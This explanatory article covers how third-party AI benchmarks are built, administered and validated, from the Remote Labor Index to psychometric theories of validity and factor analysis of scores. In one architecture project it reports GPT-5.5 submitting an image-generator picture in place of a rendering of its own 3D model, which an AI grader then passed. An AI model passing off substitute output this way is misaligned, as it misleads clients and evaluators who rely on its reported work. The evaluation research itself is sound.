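# Validity and certification of third-party AI benchmarks and their evaluators

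## What are third-party AI benchmarks, and what has to be trusted in them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks, or items, may be exam questions, software bugs to repair or complete work projects. A benchmark is third-party when someone other than the system's developer or customer runs or scores it. The term comes from product testing, where the first party is the maker, the second party is the buyer, and a third party is neither. A developer that tests its own model before release does first-party testing, and a bank that tries out a chatbot before paying for it does second-party testing. The label describes only the tester's role, so a third party may still take the developer's money or depend on it for access.

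Many decisions now depend on benchmark scores. Developers cite them when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for its newest models (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) includes a report by the outside evaluator METR (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* supports its case for GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with a test in which the model refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model. Companies use scores to choose which model to buy. In *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of benchmarking culture, Branford and Kraft (2026) say that regulators and journalists use them too. They also argue that topping a leaderboard brings a laboratory trust and commercial advantage, so investors have reason to follow the rankings as well. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to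 have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Branford and Kraft read as a requirement to benchmark them.

### One benchmark from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index is a useful example because its items are real freelance jobs and people judge the results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025 to measure how far AI can automate remote work. This is what psychologists call a construct, an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly and that a test can measure only through behaviour. As the behaviour to measure, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the completion of whole projects, from the client's written brief to the finished files, at a quality that a reasonable client would accept.

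That choice excludes a lot of freelance work. The team started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standardised test because they involved physical work, teamwork or talking to the client, or took weeks to judge. The final set covers 23 categories. The team also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have been uninformative. This makes sense for tracking progress, but it makes the score lower than the share of all freelance work that AI could do. Leaving out tutoring and project management probably has the opposite effect.

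The team recruited 358 freelancers and bought 550 of their past projects for the benchmark, at an average of $41 each. After adding some from other sources and discarding unsuitable ones, the team had 240. Each consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though the most expensive cost more than $10,000. The team published ten projects and kept 230 private so that developers could not train their models on them.

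A model cannot do such work without a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings with which it runs on a benchmark. In 2025 the prompt told agents not to ask any questions, a restriction that few human freelancers work under. The choice of harness could double a score: GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. (Out of 240 projects, that is four against two.)

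By July 2026 the harness was much stronger. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work until the first had fixed it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from a cap of $30 in 2025. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Manus, the best agent when the benchmark launched, had scored 2.5%. The harness explains some of that rise, since the Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but it is unclear how much. The centre has left the effect of larger budgets to future work.

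Three human graders then compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether the work passes. In the first round they needed only 11 minutes on average, because the failures were often obvious, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Pairs of graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement is easy when nearly everything fails, though, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the work improved. They also rechecked every project on which an AI's work had passed.

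Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and tuned it to match the human pass rate of about 3% on four older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One architecture project suggests why it passed too many. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A grader can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting the geometry, and AI agents are still bad at operating such software.

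Next, the verdicts are combined into a headline figure, the automation rate, which is the percentage of projects that pass. A small job counts as much as a large one. Other ways of combining the verdicts give different rankings. In the first round, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, 2.1%, but at the freelancers' prices Sonnet's successful projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. GPT-5 had a lower rate than either, but its successful projects were worth $1,180, more than Grok's.

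Someone then publishes a claim based on the results. In July 2026, for example, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rise from 2.5% to 16.1%, the latter being Fable 5's rate at the time. That rate covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before testing was complete. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* noted this and added that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed every missing project. The figure of 15.8% came later.

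According to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, all official scores come from the 230 private projects, but the percentages fit a total of 240. Opus 4.8's 8.33% is exactly 20 projects out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that result. The statement may just be loosely worded. But if the ten public projects are included, they make up 4% of the set and could account for half of a score of 8%, and developers could have trained on them.

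The latest scores come from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The text of Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page is older and still puts current scores in the low single digits. The 41.3% is the share of the benchmark's selected projects on which graders judged that Fable 5.2, with a particular harness and budget, matched a paid professional, so it does not mean that AI can do 41% of all remote work.

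### The test, its administration and the organisation

Anyone who acts on a figure like that has to trust the test, its administration and the organisation that runs it. Trusting the test means accepting that success on these projects is good evidence about the automation of remote work. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. Trusting the administration means accepting that the evaluator ran the agents as described and marked the results correctly. The organisation has to be competent enough to notice its own mistakes and free to publish results that a developer would dislike, even when that developer is a client. Any of the three can fail while the others hold, as when a careful laboratory administers a test with little validity.

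The UK's AI Security Institute had a failure of administration in December 2026. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The designers of its hardest range, Zero Energy, had deliberately planted no way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

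The institute chose to test the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no defenders on the network, and readers can decide whether to accept those conditions. It also disclosed that it had made a setup error, which gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

The result is still informative despite the error, because the models took over a hardened network from that starting point with no human help. The runs are weaker evidence about an attacker who begins with only the intended access, and a rerun with the fault corrected would show how much weaker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not wait for a rerun before telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That seems reasonable, since real attackers often begin with some access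 too. Readers can allow for the error only because the institute disclosed it, as the published success rate would have been the same either way.

### Who the third parties are

Some evaluators are part of government. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

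Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies what advanced models can do and how much they help people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave everyone the same programming task. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. The research group Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks and combines many scores into a capabilities index. It also tested six models on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

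University groups wrote many of the best-known tests. Princeton researchers built SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Stanford researchers built HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests. Academics often write and publish the test items but leave other organisations to run them.

Companies also run benchmarks. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index of nine tests and records what each run costs. O’Shei (2026) used its data in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* to advise software teams, reporting that Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65 but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Mercor has its own tests of professional work. On one leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by 75.5% to 73.5%, but each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so their order is uncertain. Scale Labs gives no margin of error for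 the automation rate. Irregular tests cyber skills, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one of its suites, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These categories overlap. For example, a nonprofit and a company built the Remote Labor Index together, and the company runs the human grading through Scale Labs.

### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

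Proposals for making evaluators more trustworthy use four terms from older trades that people often confuse: licensing, registration, certification and accreditation. When a house is rewired, for example, the electrician in many places needs a licence, which is permission from the authorities to do work that would otherwise be illegal. The electrician's firm may also appear on a register, a list that may require proof of training or just a form and a fee to join. When the work is finished, an inspection company tests the wiring and issues a certificate, a written statement that the wiring meets a safety standard. An accreditation body may have examined the inspection company's staff, methods and independence and recognised it as competent and impartial enough to inspect. In AI, a developer would seek certification for a model, and an evaluator would seek accreditation for itself.

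Unlike the wiring inspector, AI evaluators mostly have no detailed code to check against. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records that respondents to its public consultation on AI audits disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had settled the criteria. Some warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. NTIA still recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, told NTIA that certificates generally establish only whether a developer has followed a set of guidelines, usually written by the developer or its industry.

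## What does it mean for a benchmark to be valid?

Psychologists and educators worked out most of the theory of validity long before anyone tested a language model. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley defined a valid test as one that measures what it purports to measure, and most people would still define it that way. Validity is hard to check because, while a known weight can be used to check a bathroom scale, nobody has a known quantity of intelligence, anxiety or reasoning to check a test against.

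For several decades, testers avoided this problem by correlating test scores with an outcome they cared about, such as college grades, and treating a high correlation as validity. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This method is often good enough for a narrow purpose. For example, an employer who gives applicants a wooden-block puzzle cares only whether the score predicts how well they will do the job. The method fails when the outcome is itself a poor measure or when there is no suitable outcome.

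Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which shaped the field. They proposed validating a claim about a construct the way scientists test a theory, by working out what else should be true if the claim holds and then checking whether it is.

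Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking (0.55). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. No single result settles the question, but together they support the anxiety interpretation.

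Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relationships a nomological network. Some of the relationships must involve things people can observe, and the network's author must state it clearly enough for others to reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they can disagree about whether a test measures aggressiveness even when they have the same evidence. The same can happen with "safety" in AI, since one team may mean refusing to help build weapons and another may mean not insulting the user.

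### Interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl still counted four types of validity. Messick argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one, construct validity, and that everything else is evidence for it. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support both the way people interpret scores and the actions they base on them. This widely cited definition dates from 1989, and *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates it.

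Because the definition mentions actions, the consequences of testing also matter. Suppose a school picks the AI tutor with the best exam results, and its pupils learn less because the tutor hands out answers. The scores may accurately measure what the tutor knows, but the school was wrong to infer teaching ability from knowledge, and the poor outcome is evidence of that. Messick distinguished such cases from unwelcome consequences of an accurate measurement, which he regarded as problems of social policy.

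The American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition). The *Standards* define validity as how far theory and evidence support an interpretation of test scores for a particular purpose. By that definition, it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test", because the same scores may support one use and not another. A benchmark's developers are responsible for providing evidence for the uses they intend, and a newspaper that used the Remote Labor Index to forecast unemployment would need to provide its own evidence for that use.

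Some theorists think the definition covers too much. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are incompatible concerns that need different methods. This distinction is useful for AI. A benchmark developer can show that a test measures skill at finding software flaws, but whether a government should restrict every model above a certain score depends on much that the developer cannot test, such as the state of the country's defences.

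### Kinds of evidence

The older types of validity are now names for kinds of evidence. Content evidence concerns whether a benchmark's items fairly sample the domain in the claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers, which language models have had trouble with. A benchmark meant to support a claim about mathematical problem-solving in general must also include numbers that make the arithmetic hard.

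Criterion evidence compares scores with an independent measure of something the user cares about. If the two measurements happen at about the same time, psychologists call the evidence concurrent. A tester needs concurrent evidence before replacing an expensive measure with a cheaper one. The Center for AI Safety produced such evidence when it checked its AI grader against human graders. If the outcome comes later than the score, the evidence is predictive. For example, a software company could record each model's benchmark score when it adopts the model, then measure how much of the model's code is still in use six months later.

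The criterion may be no better than the test. For example, the company's engineers might keep bad code because nobody has time to replace it. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a measure can prove better than the standard first used to validate it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, but thermometers turned out to agree with each other and with the behaviour of gases far better than human touch did. Psychologists first accepted intelligence tests because the results agreed with teachers' opinions, and later trusted the tests over the teachers. A benchmark could likewise come to be trusted over human judges, but only if evidence of this sort accumulates.

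Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct, as when a multiple-choice reasoning test and open-ended puzzles rank models in much the same order. Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation with measures of something else. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to lack discriminant evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that the score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A developer that reports a higher BBQ accuracy may therefore have a model that reasons better rather than one that is less biased.

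The terms "convergent validity" and "discriminant validity" come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observed that any score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. Two measures of courtesy by different methods should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than a measure of courtesy does with a measure of honesty, even when the courtesy and honesty measures share a method.

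Campbell and Fiske found that, in published data, measures of different traits by the same method often correlated more strongly than measures of the same trait by different methods. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each classmate more than any particular trait. AI benchmarks also share methods, such as multiple-choice questions or an AI grader. If a grader favours long answers, wordy models will do well on every benchmark it marks, and scores on those benchmarks will correlate even if they measure different abilities.

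### Two ways to fail

Messick divided threats to validity into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. The Remote Labor Index does this if it is read as a measure of all remote work, because it excludes teamwork and conversations with clients. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure.

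Irrelevant factors can push scores down or up. A mathematics benchmark that accepts answers only in a strict format will mark some correct solutions wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately or allowing retries. Messick's example of an irrelevant factor that raises scores is a sight-reading test in which the musician has already practised the piece. A model trained on the test questions has the same advantage.

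It is hard to reduce one threat without adding to the other. Replacing exam questions with whole projects covers more of a job, but it also makes the score depend on file formats, web access and the harness. People also disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. Similarly, whether a strict output format is relevant depends on whether another program has to read the model's answer.

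Cronbach and Meehl repeated a colleague's rule for judging a test when pupils are coached for it. The test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor test if only the scores improve. The same rule works for AI models. A developer that trains a model on thousands of practice bugs has made a real improvement if the model also gets better at handling bugs in other companies' software.

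### How noise hides a relationship

Much of this evidence consists of correlations, and random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The true r is the correlation that error-free measures would show. Reliability is the share of score variance, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between test-takers.

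Suppose a coding benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, managers' ratings of the models' work have a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation between the two is 0.9. The observed correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.57. Someone who sees 0.57 might dismiss the benchmark as a mediocre guide to real work, when most of the drop from 0.9 comes from the unreliability of the ratings. If the ratings were as reliable as the benchmark, the observed correlation would be 0.72.

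Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the standard deviation is 10 points for their true scores and 5 points for the noise, the reliability is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Among the leading models alone, the standard deviation of true scores may be only 5 points, which lowers the reliability to 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5, even though the items and the noise are the same. This is one reason to be careful with a finding that two benchmarks disagree about the best models.

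Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but this assumes that the errors in X and Y are unrelated. If the same faulty harness cuts off some models' answers on both benchmarks, the shared error can make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. The formula also can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, because such a test may still be perfectly reliable.

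### From solving issues to doing a job

The measurement theorist Michael Kane supplied a procedure for making Messick's overall judgement, which is hard to make without one. Whoever proposes an interpretation writes out every inference and assumption that leads from the test-taker's performance to the conclusion, and then to any decision. Others can then check whether the argument is complete and coherent and each step is plausible. The usual steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

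A benchmark in the style of SWE-bench might have 500 items, each a real bug report or feature request from a public code repository. The model changes the code, and the item counts as solved if the changed code passes the repository's automated tests. If a model solves 400 items, or 80%, someone might conclude that it can do a software engineer's job, and a company might consider replacing an engineer with it.

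Scoring is the step from what the model did to the figure of 80%. It assumes that code passing the tests fixes the problem. But a change may pass and still break something the tests don't cover, or be so clumsy that the project's maintainers would refuse it. If they would refuse a fifth of the passing changes, only 320 of the 500 issues, or 64%, have an acceptable fix. This step is weak, but engineers can repair it by reviewing a sample of the passing changes.

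Generalisation goes from the model's score on these 500 issues to its likely performance on similar issues it has not faced. It assumes that the sample is representative and that the model had not already seen the answers. SWE-bench itself draws on popular Python projects and could include only issues that somebody had already fixed and written tests for. So 80% may be a reasonable estimate for well-described bugs in well-kept Python code, but it is much less reliable for a bank's thirty-year-old payment system.

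The argument fails at extrapolation, the step from solving issues to doing the job. An engineer also works out what a vague request means, decides what not to build, reviews colleagues' code and deals with failures in the middle of the night. The benchmark tests none of this, so even a score of 100% would not support the conclusion. Long projects add another gap. If a project needs ten changes in a row, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and nobody catches the failures, the whole project succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8^10). Real teams do catch failures, which improves the odds but takes the time of the engineers the company hoped to replace. The model may well be able to do the job, but showing that would require other evidence, such as a trial of several months in which it takes on an engineer's full duties.

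Even with such a trial, the decision to replace someone would depend on further assumptions about cost, who is responsible for mistakes, and how much damage an unnoticed mistake does. A more modest claim needs fewer assumptions. If the company only wants to know whether the model would save its engineers time on routine Python bugs, a score of 80% and a review of fifty sample fixes might be enough.

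### Does the attribute have to exist?

Kane's procedure does not require "software engineering ability" to be a real property of the model, which some critics consider a basic mistake. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough, since a bathroom scale does not measure height even though people's height and weight correlate at around 0.8.

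On this account, validity is a fact about the test that holds whether or not anyone has evidence for it. Cronbach and Meehl instead wanted to state validity as a matter of degree. In one of their examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring that correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variance in the scores is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a correlation of 0.60 with a better measure of creativity suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The test's validity is therefore between 36% and 84%.

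For AI, the dispute matters most with tests of tendencies such as deceptiveness. Suppose a model misleads users in 12% of a benchmark's scenarios. If models differ in an underlying disposition to deceive, and that disposition causes the differences in scores, then the 12% suggests that the model may also mislead users in untested situations. But the score might instead reflect several unrelated habits, such as flattering users in one scenario and misremembering a file in another. Borsboom and colleagues would then have to say that the benchmark does not measure deceptiveness. An evaluator who follows Kane could still defend the score as a record of how often the model misled users in these scenarios, provided that nobody claims it shows more than that.

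The two sides also recommend different research, though they may disagree less in practice than in principle. Borsboom and colleagues want validators to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, instead of concentrating on the attribute's relations with other attributes. For a model, that could mean reading transcripts of its attempts, or training it to be more or less deceptive and seeing whether its score changes. Cronbach and Meehl also valued the study of processes, and cited a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

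The definition in the *Standards* better suits a buyer or regulator who must decide this year and cannot wait for a theory of what deceptiveness is. But newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if they measure largely different things. Requiring that the property being measured cause the scores helps guard against treating similar rankings as proof that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

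### Do theories about people apply to models?

Two 2021 papers did much to bring these ideas into computing. *Measurement and Fairness*, by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, discusses AI systems as measuring instruments. It argues that a system that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending is measuring something unobservable, and that many arguments about the system's fairness are about how to define and measure that risk. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, discusses tests of AI systems. Its title refers to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The paper argues that a finite dataset can no more represent general ability in language or vision than a museum can hold everything, and that developers should make narrower claims.

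Neither argument depends on a model having a mind like a person's, and neither does Messick's theory. He wrote that scores could describe groups, objects and institutions as well as people. Validation means stating a claim and looking for evidence that could defeat it, whether the claim is about a language model or a hospital.

Psychologists' evidence about how well exams work for people does not readily transfer to language models, because exams for humans take for granted abilities that examiners never need to test. A student who can solve a hard competition problem can nearly always multiply two large numbers, given paper and time, and will not fail because the examiner rephrased the question. Bean and colleagues note that human exams seldom repeat a question in different words, though small changes of wording are known to affect language models. So even if a medical licensing exam predicts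 how well human doctors perform, a hospital can infer little about a model that passes it until someone studies whether the exam also predicts how well models perform.

That is hard because there are so few AI models to test. An exam board may have many thousands of candidates, but Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families. Because related models tend to score alike, the researchers had to treat each family as a unit when they estimated uncertainty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, but the responses come from only 444 models, and some of the datasets cover just 11. The same paper warns that AI systems also change over time and violate the assumptions of the statistical models used to analyze tests.

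Psychologists usually validate a new test against an established one, but few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated in this way. When two reasoning benchmarks disagree, either may be faulty, or they may be based on different definitions of reasoning. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks with each other. This can reveal a problem with a label such as "reasoning" but cannot always identify the faulty test.

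Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless repetitions of a test, with the person forgetting each one before the next. This is only a thought experiment for people, but an evaluator can restart a model from the same state a thousand times, which makes models better test subjects in this respect. The resulting average describes the model together with its harness and settings, so when any of them is updated, the evaluator has to check whether the old evidence still applies.

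## Do current benchmarks measure what they claim?

Many papers that introduce a benchmark offer little evidence that it is valid. Bean and colleagues selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, drawn from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed the articles to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522, which 29 expert reviewers then checked by hand.

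About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, 37% defined a concept that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness", and 41% used a widely accepted definition. In 12% of the papers, all the items came from convenience samples, meaning datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% relied partly on such samples. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 47% presented no evidence of validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence a developer's suggestion that the design captured what users want.

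These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers what developers wrote about their benchmarks. A benchmark may work well even if its paper never argues that it does, so researchers have to look at the scores to find out.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai and colleagues gave each of 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks a label, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, based on what its developers said it measured. They then ranked 53 models on every benchmark and checked whether the rankings correlated strongly between benchmarks with the same label and weakly between those with different labels. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on answer format, which left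 48.

Safety benchmarks did worse on convergence. Correlations among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection were often close to zero or negative, so a developer could do well on one refusal benchmark and badly on another. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other much better, but most failed on discrimination. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. A high "reasoning" score may therefore reflect little more than the model's general capability.

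Desai and colleagues warn that many safety concepts may have several parts, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. One pair of labels, refusal and over-refusal, was related as the developers of over-refusal tests had expected. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones, and models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second.

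When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two benchmarks would rank models, sharing an answer format had about twice the weight of claiming to measure the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by an AI grader and all others, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer improved the prediction. Campbell and Fiske found the same effect of method in schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates. The effect also appeared among the bias benchmarks, where a benchmark's rankings for gender bias were more similar to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias.

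Reading the items can explain some of the odd results. BBQ, for example, is a bias test whose accuracy score behaves like a reasoning score. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

### One ability or several?

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make almost any two capability benchmarks agree. Factor analysis is the usual tool for studying this. It looks for a small number of hidden factors that could account for the correlations among many tests:

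x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, and f is the model's level on each hidden factor. The table L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that test, including noise. Suppose there is only one factor, and two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on it. With standardised scores, the tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something that the single factor doesn't account for, and the analyst may add a second. Researchers name the factors themselves by looking at which tests load on each one.

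Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) tended to score higher on it, and Kearns suspected the factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

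Part of the trouble is that ordinary factor analysis assumes straight lines. A score can't rise above 100%, so it has to level off as models improve. Item response theory, which exam boards use to analyse questions, has a curve for this. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. One unit above that, P is 73% if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. Multiple-choice tests need a third parameter, because a model that guesses among four options will still be right a quarter of the time.

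Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores along such a curve. The model also allows for each task's errors separately. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve probably accounts for most of the change, although Kearns attributes it to separating scale from capability. The three new factors also still rise with size.

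In the more useful test, Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from their estimated capabilities. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't account for errors specific to each task. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56 and was worse than Kearns's method on all 19 tasks. Models of the same size therefore seem to differ in ways that carry over across tasks.

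*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, measure anything that the academic tests don't. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead of size.

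In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own and found no such factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Under the rule fixed in advance, a factor counted only if it explained more variance than it would in random data, and no second factor did. The test covered only 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different effort settings, so it could easily have missed a small factor.

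Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised that to 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement, which suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one thing.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the whole set has more than one dimension, but these results don't link the extra dimensions to economic work. The improvement also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data worse. The number of abilities researchers find also depends on how they process the scores. Kearns's transformation broke up the dominant factor in one dataset, but a similar transformation raised the dominant factor's share to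 92% in Zhu's.

### Faulty items

The same tools can find bad questions. If stronger models get an item wrong more often than weaker ones, its answer key may be mistaken or its wording ambiguous. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports the results of 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlation between success on a question and the score on all the others was 0.84 for one question, but near zero or negative for some.

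An item can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, is supposed to test deduction. It gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and asks what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the items by how models performed on them, the groups matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models apparently tended to name different animals, which affected their scores along with any skill at deduction.

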